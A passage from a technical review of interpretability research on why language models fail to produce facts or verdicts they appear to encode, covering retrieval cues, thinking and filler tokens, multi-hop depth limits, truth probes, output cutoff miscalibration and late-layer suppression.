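| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct cue raised production by 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese over the matched retry, and it helped in all 12 combinations of model and language. In one especially clear case, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when given a definition of "unilateralism". When told that the word begins with "u", it gave the right answer in all 20 samples. It never did so in the 20 samples without the letter, or in any with a wrong letter.

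### Retrieval or a search through known words

The wrong-letter condition rules out the possibility that any hint at all would have helped. In another control, the cue was the first letter of an invented word. The models produced that word in none of 1,600 English attempts and one of 1,596 Chinese attempts, so they weren't assembling new strings to fit the hint. In a further control, the cue was the first letter of a decoy, a real word that isn't the right answer, and the models produced the decoy for 14 to 21% of the English items. Given the correct letter on the same items, they produced the right word 53 to 73% of the time.

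These results leave two explanations. The letter may help the model retrieve a word that the definition had already partly activated. Or the model may search the words it knows that begin with "u" for one that fits the definition. Such a search would also avoid invented words, fail with a wrong letter and favour the right word over a decoy that fits the definition less well.

One comparison favours retrieval, because the models produced the right word 61.8% of the time and the decoy 32.9% when both fitted the English definition about equally well. But this result comes from only 44 definitions, and the Chinese figures were almost equal, at 32.0% and 30.8%. To settle the question, researchers would need to find the word in the hidden states before the model sees the letter, which Xia and colleagues did not attempt.

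The finding also may not extend from words to facts. The same procedure on 300 questions about capital cities, chemical elements and two-digit multiplication recovered only 2.0% of the failures that the models could recognise, compared with 1.3% for a wrong letter. Xia and colleagues point out that a product is computed and has no stored word form for a letter to bring out, but that doesn't explain any failures on capitals or elements. Sok and colleagues corrected many factual errors by supplying the first token of the answer, but a token can contain much more of the answer than one letter.

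### What a model reports about its own failures

People with a word on the tip of their tongue usually know it. Xia and colleagues let the models reply "TOT" (tip of the tongue) if they felt they knew a word but couldn't retrieve it, or "DK" (don't know) if they didn't know it. The odds of a "TOT" reply were about the same whether or not the model could recognise the word (odds ratio 1.06, 95% interval 0.75 to 1.50). How often a model replied "TOT" depended mostly on its model family. Across 14 models and 1,503 English items, the number of "TOT" replies ranged from 4 for Gemma-3-27B to 1,468 for Mistral-7B.

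Signals computed from the models were more informative about whether they would fail at all. The table gives each signal's lowest and highest AUC for separating failed from successful answers across four models and two languages.

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Confidence from 0 to 100, stated by the model | 0.50–0.59 |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if it would recognise the word | 0.52–0.70 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.58–0.72 |
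| Variety among the 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being correct | 0.72–0.84 |

The probe and the probability of "Yes" can both be computed before the model generates anything, but neither they nor the other signals reliably distinguished words that the model recognises from words that it doesn't. The failure rate of the other five models on the same item was a much better predictor, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, so the probe may mostly detect difficult items. The probe is the only part of the study that uses hidden states, and the evidence that the missing words are available is behavioural.

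### Thinking before answering

The models also recovered many of the missing words when asked to think step by step without a cue. With five samples per condition, this prompt raised the rate at which they produced the words by 31 points in English and 6 in Chinese, compared with the matched retry.

WikiProfile showed that thinking recovers many facts that models encode but can't recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated why, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, in which a user can turn thinking on or off without changing the weights. It tested them on two sets of 1,000 questions, with difficult factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and simple template questions from EntityQuestions, such as "Who is the author of [X]?".

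They measured pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If *c* of *n* samples are correct, the estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right twice. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@50 is 75%.

Thinking raised pass@*k* for every model on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as *k* increased. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@*k* at some values of *k*. The persistent gap suggests that thinking brings out answers the model would otherwise almost never give. If thinking only made fairly likely answers more likely, repeated sampling without thinking would catch up.

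Thinking doesn't seem to help mainly by breaking complicated questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and thinking did not help more on the questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning. There were few of those questions, so the comparison is imprecise.

### Filler text and related facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether thinking text can help regardless of its content. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original, and had the model answer after reading it. With thinking off, the model's accuracy on a single attempt was 0.206 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.457 for EntityQuestions. The filler raised these figures to 0.262 and 0.554. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the improvement didn't come only from switching the model into its thinking mode.

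Gekhman and colleagues call this the computational buffer effect: the model uses the extra tokens for computation that doesn't depend on their meaning. On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved performance up to a total input of about 2,048 tokens, but performance declined at 4,096 and beyond.

With real thinking, accuracy on a single attempt was about 0.28 and 0.57 on nearly the same questions, so filler accounted for most of the improvement in a model's first answer. Filler did less well over many attempts, and no amount of it matched real thinking on a combined measure that gives more weight to large values of *k*.

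The content of the thinking also matters. The model's thinking rarely contained a logical derivation but often listed related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that restated the question or linked the answer to it, and gave the rest to the model with thinking turned off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. Removing every mention of the answer reduced the benefit but didn't eliminate it.

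For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when thinking was off. When it thought first, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. With thinking off, it also answered correctly when given that list with the statement that Birendra was the tenth king removed. Given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Gekhman and colleagues call the list's effect factual priming, by analogy with the way one concept makes related concepts easier for people to recall.

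A model that supplies its own context can also introduce false facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini with web search to check the facts in each reasoning trace. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the final answers were correct when every intermediate fact was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Harder questions could cause both kinds of error, so they also compared different attempts at the same question. For each question, they plotted the success rate after thinking with false facts against the success rate after thinking with only true ones. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. This suggests that false facts do some harm, but some of the success rates are based on as few as ten attempts, and random error in the rates for true facts would also pull the slope below 1.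 A stronger test would insert false facts into otherwise sound thinking and measure the effect.

### When the first lookup finishes too late

None of these experiments shows what happens inside the model. There is a more specific explanation for failures on questions that require two facts in sequence, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model first has to identify John Lennon (the bridge entity) and then look up his spouse, Yoko Ono. Within a single pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Suppose only layers 5 to 15 can look up Lennon's spouse, and the model doesn't identify Lennon until layer 18. The second fact is in the weights, but the computation has already passed the layers that could retrieve it.

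In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of this in six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata and focused on those a model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. They excluded questions that a model could answer without the first entity or the first relation, since a model might associate the song "Imagine" directly with Yoko Ono.

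The researchers read the hidden states with Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a separate prompt. The examples in that prompt make the model likely to name and describe whatever the copied state represents. If the model writes "John Lennon", the state probably represents him.

The bridge entity was readable at the last token of "The spouse of the performer of Imagine" in 41 to 78% of cases, mostly in the early layers. The final answer usually appeared later, at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. This fits the depth explanation, but in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

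Biran and colleagues then tried to repair the failures with a form of activation patching called back-patching. They recorded a hidden state at a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the state at the same position in an earlier layer. This lets the information pass again through the layers that may hold the missing fact. For 32 to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position, patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

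This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a question counted as a success if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, so each question had many chances to succeed. Biran and colleagues present back-patching as a tool for analysis and acknowledge that it isn't a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

*When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) added a control that inserts the hidden state from a different prompt with a different answer. In the first run, moving a state from layer 16 to layer 13 succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 29.0% for the control. In the second run, which used more questions, this advantage shrank to 2.8 points, and moving a state from layer 19 to layer 10 looked better, at 40.0% against 31.2%. In the third run, the first pair of layers was ahead again and the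 second showed no clear benefit. The paper concludes that back-patching effects of this size can't reliably locate the second lookup. The depth explanation could still be right, but back-patching gives little evidence for it.

### Upper layers that never learned the second lookup

Better evidence comes from small models whose training researchers can control. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts. The training data stated every fact individually, but its two-step questions used only 95% of them. The model learned to answer new two-step questions when the second fact came from that 95%, but stayed near chance when it came from the other 5%, even though the model could recall the same fact when asked directly.

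The hidden states suggest that the model fails some two-step questions because its upper layers learned to look up a fact only if it had appeared second in a two-step training question. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only turn it into an output token. A two-step question needs the upper layers to do a second lookup. A linear formula could predict the final hidden state from layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-step questions, which supports this explanation.

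Zhang and colleagues then gave the lower four layers and the upper four the same weights, so that the upper layers could do any lookup the lower ones could. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact came from the 5%, and to 84% when both did. On ordinary-language questions built from Wikidata, this looped model reached 79% and 66% in the same two cases. An architectural change based on the explanation thus fixed most of the failure, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than finding, after the fact, a pair of layers that works.

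How the model represents the bridge entity may also matter. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) restored two-step answers in small transformers by adding training examples whose input and output are the same entity. These examples contain no new facts about the entity. They may teach the model to give an inferred entity the same representation as one that appears in the input, so that the existing lookup works on both.

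A related problem occurs in models that process images. Such a model may have to identify a person in a photograph before it can recall a fact about them, and it may identify them only after the early layers that would normally add related information to the name. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) copied the outputs of early MLP layers from the original language model into the image model built on it. This recovered some of the lost factual recall and worked better than copying the outputs of later layers.

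### Whether models take the steps in order

The depth explanation assumes that a model finds the bridge entity first and the answer second. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested this on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with questions of two to four steps. For two-step questions, the expected order held. In Llama, the bridge entity was readable at the subject's position by layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the last position by layer 10.1. For four-step questions, the order reversed, with the final answer readable by layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity only by layer 5.6.

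Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers recall many loosely associated facts at once, including possible final answers, and that attention in the later layers selects among them. But Llama may depend little on the answer that Patchscopes can already read in the early layers at the last position, because corrupting the early hidden states there had a much weaker effect than corrupting those at the subject. Corrupting the last position had a stronger effect in GPT-J, the weaker model.

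They also offer a different explanation for the failures. When Llama could state every component fact separately, it still failed 41% of two-step questions and 59% of four-step questions. In these failures, the later facts were less readable in the early layers than in successful cases, and the right answer often didn't stand out in the later layers. On this account, the model recalls the facts too weakly from the multi-step wording, or its attention doesn't extract them strongly enough, so a lack of remaining layers need not be the cause.

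The limit is also less severe in larger models. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 46%, or 60% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. On three-step questions, the filler raised Gemini's score from 18% to 34%. Greenblatt could not formally switch off Gemini's thinking and counted any response that visibly contained thinking as wrong, but hidden thinking may still have inflated these scores.

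Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models couldn't combine two invented facts learned through additional training, but could sometimes combine one of them with a fact they already knew. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that models trained from scratch did only slightly better than guessing when answering two-step questions directly, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

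### Why writing a fact can do more than filler

Filler adds positions where the model can compute in parallel, but it doesn't make the longest chain of computation any longer, so the benefit in these results is unlikely to come from extra layers. At each layer of a transformer, a token can read only what earlier tokens contained when they entered that layer. If John Lennon first becomes readable at layer 18 of one filler token, layer 5 of the next filler token still can't use that information.

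When the model itself writes "John Lennon", the name enters the next pass at the first layer, so every layer can process it, including the early ones that normally look up facts about a named person. The same is true when the model writes a list of Nepalese kings, which may partly explain why related facts help more than filler of the same length.

Nobody has yet confirmed this by examining a model's hidden states while it reasons about a factual question. Gekhman et al. and Greenblatt inferred the effects of filler from the models' answers alone. The studies that read or changed hidden states used models that answered immediately, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. Reading the hidden states at each filler token would show whether the missing fact appears gradually or only once the model starts to answer.

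## Answers present in the hidden state but lost at the output

A model can retrieve a fact, carry it into the hidden state that produces the answer, and still answer wrongly. The first evidence came from probes that judged statements more accurately than the models' own answers did. Later experiments traced where the information is lost. In the most thoroughly documented case, little is lost. The output scores mostly rank correct items above incorrect ones, and the main fault is a misplaced cutoff between the two possible answers.

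### Probes that outperformed the models' answers

Researchers usually train a probe on examples labelled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did without the labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be right answers to a clear question. They take a question such as "Did Michael Jordan play basketball?" and run the model on it twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The probe converts the two hidden states into *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, the probabilities that each version is true. Training looks for the probe with the lowest average value of

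loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, which favor neither answer, give 0.25, and contradictory probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. Before training, Burns and colleagues subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word.

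Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of two-choice questions, most of which require reading or common sense rather than recall of facts. Averaged over five models, direct answers were right 62.8% of the time and CCS 71.2%. But many of the direct errors came from a bias towards one of the two answers. When they moved the cutoff so that each model gave both answers equally often, direct accuracy rose to 67.2%, which closed more than half the gap. In one model, CCS also stayed accurate when wrongly answered questions placed before the prompt made the direct answers worse.

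Without labels, it is hard to be sure what CCS has found. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent difference left after the subtraction may not be knowledge. If each prompt mentions a character's opinion, for example, then whether the character agrees with the statement also flips between the "Yes" and "No" versions, so a probe for agreement would satisfy the loss just as well as a probe for truth.

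In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a probe, a small neural network, on labelled hidden states from five topics and tested it on the sixth. At each model's best layer, the probe's accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. When prompted to judge the same sentences, OPT was at most 56% accurate.

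OPT tended to favour the word "true", so Azaria and Mitchell divided the probability of "true" by that of "false" and counted a sentence as true only if the ratio was above average. This should cancel a constant bias, yet accuracy was still only 54%, so a misplaced cutoff doesn't explain OPT's failure on these factual sentences. Azaria and Mitchell don't report this comparison for Llama 2. They also picked the best layer after seeing the test results, which slightly overstates the probe's accuracy.

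A probe that reads a finished sentence also has an advantage over the model that wrote it, because the model can't take back a token once it has written it. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a model that describes Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco, as a town in Africa "located in the republic of". Morocco is a kingdom, so the model can't finish the sentence correctly, and it writes "Niger". The hidden states may reveal that the sentence is false, but only after the model has written it.

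Their probe was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had generated. Its best accuracy was 64%, which rose to 71% when the researchers used some of the sentences to choose a better cutoff. With the original cutoff, the probe had classified too many plausible sentences as true, so a probe's cutoff can be misplaced too.

Disagreements between a probe and a model's output, which some researchers have compared to deception, are of at least three kinds. In confabulation, the model gives an answer that it only slightly favours. In deception, the probe and the output confidently contradict each other. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the output on others. Across several models and datasets, most disagreements occur when the probe or the output is uncertain. Only a minority therefore resemble deception, and much of a probe's advantage may come from handling uncertain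 cases better.

### The signal at the answer's own tokens

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) investigated which token a probe should read. For a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", earlier researchers typically probed the end of the question or the end of the reply. Orgad and colleagues probed the word "Hartford", which they call the exact answer. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets.

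The table shows how well each signal separated correct from incorrect replies by Mistral 7B Instruct, measured by AUC. AUC is the chance that a random correct reply scores higher than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

| Signal | Trivia questions | Pronoun references | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among the exact answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
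| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe at the end of the question reads the hidden state before the model has answered, so it can only detect whether the model is likely to get the question right. The probe at the exact answer can also detect something about the answer itself. On trivia, though, it did only modestly better than the logits, scoring 0.83 against 0.79 in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

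Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 replies to each question and used the probe to choose one. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the right answer, once. The probe chose "Blaenavon". Among trivia questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, the probe chose the right answer 53% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice.

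The probe can improve accuracy most on these questions. Across all trivia questions, choosing answers with the probe raised Mistral's accuracy from 63% to 71%, while choosing the most frequent reply gave 67%. In the version of Mistral without instruction tuning (the training that makes a model follow requests), the probe reached only 62%, slightly worse than the model's usual answer. It sometimes rejected correct answers that the model gave most of the time.

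The probes also transferred poorly between tasks. A probe trained on one dataset seemed to work on many others, but little of this transfer remained after Orgad and colleagues subtracted what they could predict from the logits alone. The remaining transfer was mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth rather than one general one.

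Models may have more than one truth signal even for factual questions. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question and measured how a probe's predictions changed across 12 models and four question datasets. It proposes that some truth signals depend on that flow, while others come from the generated answer alone. The second kind might reflect how plausible the answer looks, without any comparison with the fact the user asked about.

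*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes, including one of the kind Azaria and Mitchell used, on transformed versions of true and false statements. It concludes that the models' representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance to familiar text. So a probe's score on one set of neatly worded sentences is a poor guide to how much a model knows in general.

### Three ways to lose a verdict

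None of these studies shows at which step the output goes wrong. Villuri and colleagues designed a task for this purpose. The model reads a list of premises and a proposed conclusion, and it must answer YES if the conclusion follows and NO if it doesn't. The margin *m* is the gap between the logits of YES and NO. As before, it equals the dot product of the final hidden state *h* with the readout direction *u*:

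*m* = *u* · *h* = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

If the software can choose only between these two tokens, the model answers YES when *m* is above zero and NO when it is below. Whatever *h* contains about the argument is therefore reduced to a single number, and then to whether that number is above or below zero. Both steps can lose information but can't add any.

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible causes by comparing how well the margin and a probe rank valid conclusions above invalid ones.

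| Cause | AUC of the probe | AUC of the margin | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | moving the cutoff |
| Misalignment | high | about 0.5 | access to the hidden states |
| Absence | low | low | nothing, since there is no verdict to recover |

The third coordinate in the basketball example is a case of misalignment, because a probe could read it but it had no effect on the choice between the two sports. A repair might realign the directions that encode the knowledge with those that drive the prediction. In miscalibration, the readout direction is good enough, but all the margins fall on the same side of zero.

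Six invented margins show how this works. The first three conclusions are valid and the last three are not.

| Conclusion | Valid? | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 4 | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 5.2 | YES | 1.2 | YES |
| B | yes | 4.6 | YES | 0.6 | YES |
| C | yes | 3.9 | YES | −0.1 | NO |
| D | no | 4.1 | YES | 0.1 | YES |
| E | no | 3.4 | YES | −0.6 | NO |
| F | no | 2.8 | YES | −1.2 | NO |

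Every margin is positive, so the model answers YES six times and gets three right. The margins contain much more information than the answers. The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion, all except C and D, which gives an AUC of 0.89. The average margin is 4, about five standard deviations above zero. Subtracting 4 from each margin raises the number of right answers to four. The AUC stays at 0.89 and the errors on C and D remain, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the order of the margins, and C and D are in the wrong order.

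### A model that always answered YES

Villuri and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern in Qwen3-0.6B. They gave the model 600 valid conclusions and 600 invalid ones, built from 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas. Each invalid conclusion differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, usually an added or removed negation. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%.

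A linear probe on layer 18 had an AUC of 0.96 on logical structures that were not in its training data. The margin, which requires no training, had an AUC of 0.89. Most of the information that the probe found had therefore reached the model's logits. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and none of the 1,200 margins was negative.

They then corrected the cutoff by choosing a single value using 29 of the structures, applying it to the remaining one, and repeating this for every structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Placing the cutoff at the median margin worked just as well and needed no labelled examples, though it required knowing that half the conclusions were valid. A common shortcut, which estimates the bias from prompts with placeholders instead of real content, reached only 56%.

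Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the correction. The average margin dropped from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 82%. The AUC of the margin hardly changed, from 0.88 to 0.89, so the examples seem to have helped mainly by moving the margins relative to the cutoff, and much less by improving the model's logic. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy further, to 90%, so reasoning probably adds computation that a better cutoff can't replace.

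The same measurements on larger Qwen3 models give a different picture:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a corrected cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The cutoff was already well placed in the 4B and 8B models. The 8B model did worse in free text because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's advantage over the margin shrank to about 0.01, but a probe still gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model got wrong.

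Even in larger models, the position of the cutoff depended on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, using five models from three families. Accuracy was lower when the average margin was further from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The quality of the ranking varied much less.

They also found a failure that changing the cutoff can't fix. When they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, so that "B" meant that the conclusion followed and "A" that it didn't, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse, apparently because the model reached the right verdict and matched it to the wrong letter.

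The constant YES seems to come from a bias that small models acquire during their initial training on text, not from later training that rewards agreeable replies. Before that later training, the 0.6B model's average margin was already 2.6 standard deviations above zero, while the 4B model's was close to zero.

### What the probe could detect without the logic

A probe could partly succeed by recognising implausible conclusions, since a sentence with an added "not" often looks odd by itself. Villuri and colleagues tested this by removing the premises. A probe on the resulting hidden states still had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.96 with the premises, so much of the signal was unrelated to whether the conclusion followed. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion swapped the roles of two things while keeping the same words, as in "the nurse called the doctor" and "the doctor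 called the nurse". In those cases, the AUC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them.

They built a second task that excludes this shortcut. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model must judge whether a statement such as "the ant is at (−3, 2)" is true. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path, so the statement alone does not reveal whether it is true, and a probe given only the statement scored exactly 0.50.

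The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so the model had hardly computed the position. This is close to pure absence, and it shows the method doesn't find hidden verdicts everywhere. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70, so the margin's gain over the chance level of 0.5 was less than half the probe's. The short paths therefore look more like misalignment than miscalibration, and the conclusion that most hidden knowledge is already in the logits may depend on the task.

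In a further experiment, the models wrote conclusions instead of judging them. Villuri and colleagues compared probes with a baseline that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For the 4B model, the baseline had an AUC of 0.95 under a strict definition of correctness, and the probe had 0.82. The models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone could recognise without looking inside the network. When the researchers labelled answers by matching keywords, the probe did about as well as the baseline, but only because the labels depended partly on what the text looked like.

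### How far this applies to facts

The prompts in these experiments contain all the information needed to answer, so none of it has to come from the model's weights. The tasks are synthetic, and the largest model has 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues didn't test the cutoff causally by changing the hidden states, but changing the cutoff itself had the effect they predicted.

More importantly, the same cutoff applies to every question in a yes-or-no task. When a user asks what sport Michael Jordan plays, "basketball" competes with "baseball", and the next question involves different words. Subtracting a constant from the logit of "baseball" might fix this answer, but it would damage answers about actual baseball players. A single correction can therefore fix a tendency to call every statement true, but it can't select the right answer to each open-ended question.

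On factual tasks, moving the cutoff closed about half of the gap for the two-choice questions that Burns and colleagues used, but did almost nothing for OPT on the sentences about cities and animals. A cutoff also can't explain the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found in *Inside-Out*, because they compared answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every answer's score would leave the order unchanged. That gap looks more like misalignment, except for whatever part comes from training the probe.

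### Right answers among the runners-up

However, open questions could share one bias if the prompt allows the model to decline, because the same word then competes with the right answer on every question. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a prompt that tells the model to reply "unsure" if it doesn't know. Its two examples ask for the capital of China and the capital of an invented country, and the answer given for the invented country is "unsure".

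One study examined the most probable tokens at the start of each answer. In one of its examples, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington State but also gives a high probability to Olympia, the right answer. The study defines Hits@*k* as the share of questions for which the right answer is among the *k* most probable tokens. On questions about the most popular tenth of entities in a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B had an ordinary accuracy of 10%, but its Hits@5 was 48% and its Hits@100 was 91%.

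These figures overstate what the model knows. Tao and colleagues counted a token as a match if it shared any three consecutive letters with the right answer, so "New" would count for New York, New Delhi and Isaac Newton. Among a hundred tokens, such matches will often occur by chance, which may be why Hits@100 was almost as high for obscure entities (87%). Llama 3 8B also scored higher than Llama 3 70B on questions about films and books, which would be surprising if the measure reflected stored knowledge.

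A second experiment provides better evidence, because the model has to produce the full answer. When a model began to reply "unsure", Tao and colleagues removed that option, along with empty strings and very short or common words. They then added the most probable remaining token to the prompt and let the model continue. The table shows accuracy on the questions about popular entities.

| Model | With "unsure" allowed | With "unsure" removed |
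|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 11.2% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 3.9% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% | 16.7% |

Allowing the models to say "unsure" had suppressed some right answers, and in Llama 3 70B it suppressed about as many as the model still gave. But most of the suppressed answers were probably wrong. In Llama 3 8B, more than half of all replies on this dataset were uninformative, and removing the option added only 4 percentage points of right answers. Tao and colleagues present the procedure as a way to measure the effect and don't recommend it for practical use. Someone who values a right answer more than they mind a wrong one might still prefer a prompt that doesn't offer "unsure".

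### Suppression in the last layers

The cutoff and the word "unsure" both affect the final choice between logits. The right answer may also be ahead at some layer before later components lower it, as the MLP layer did in the basketball example. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using letter-counting prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers almost evenly.

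Linear probes nevertheless recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers when they read the last token of the word. They worked on words that weren't in their training data, and whether or not the model answered correctly. Accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Some of the information is therefore lost before the last layers could suppress it.

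Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to intermediate hidden states on about 100 counting prompts that a model got wrong. At each stage, they measured the gap between the probability of the model's eventual answer and that of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap grew by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last MLP layer, 9 at the final attention heads and 8 at the final MLP layer. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the growth, about 7.5 points, came at the final MLP layer. Datta and colleagues call these components a negative circuit that overrides the right count in favour of a simple pattern, such as always answering 1.

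However, the gap can also grow when nothing suppresses the right answer. Suppose that before the final layer the lens gives 2% to "1" and 1% to "2", the right answer, because the model hasn't yet settled on a number. If the final layer then raises these probabilities to 55% and 30%, the gap grows from 1 percentage point to 25, although the right answer becomes 30 times as probable. Since Datta and colleagues chose prompts that the model got wrong, the gap had to end up positive. They acknowledge that their measure combines a rise in the wrong answer's probability with a fall in the right one's.

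The logit lens can also miss information that the unembedding can't yet map to the right tokens, so a probe might recover the count even if it never appears in the lens. In that case, the last layers would have failed to use the right answer rather than suppressed it.

Activation patching can test a component's effect more directly. Datta and colleagues ran a model on one prompt, such as a question about the letter "a" in "apple", and copied the output of a single attention head into a run with a different word or letter. If the head carries the count, the copy should move the second run towards the answer to the first. They expressed the effect as a share of the original difference between the two runs:

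restoration = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

Δ is the logit of the first prompt's right answer minus the average logit of its two main competitors. A value of 1 means that the copy fully restores the first run's preference, and a negative value means that it moves the model further from that preference. One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B had a negative effect of 10 to 15%, which is consistent with suppression. No single head appeared to carry most of the information about the count.

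This supports the account only in part. The researchers patched only between prompts where the model favoured the right answer in the first run, but the logit lens evidence comes from prompts it got wrong. The negative head therefore lowers the right answer's score when the model succeeds, but it may not cause the failures. The main results also concern MLP layers, where the patching evidence is less clear. Switching off the suspected components (ablation) would show whether the model then counts correctly.

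Researchers could adapt a simpler test from the work on margins, since a model that always answers 1 closely resembles one that always answers YES. They could subtract each number's average logit over a balanced set of prompts and check whether the right count then ranks first. If it did, the last layers would have added a constant bias, and subtracting three constants would correct most of the errors. Otherwise, the count that the probes found would never have reached the logits in a usable form.

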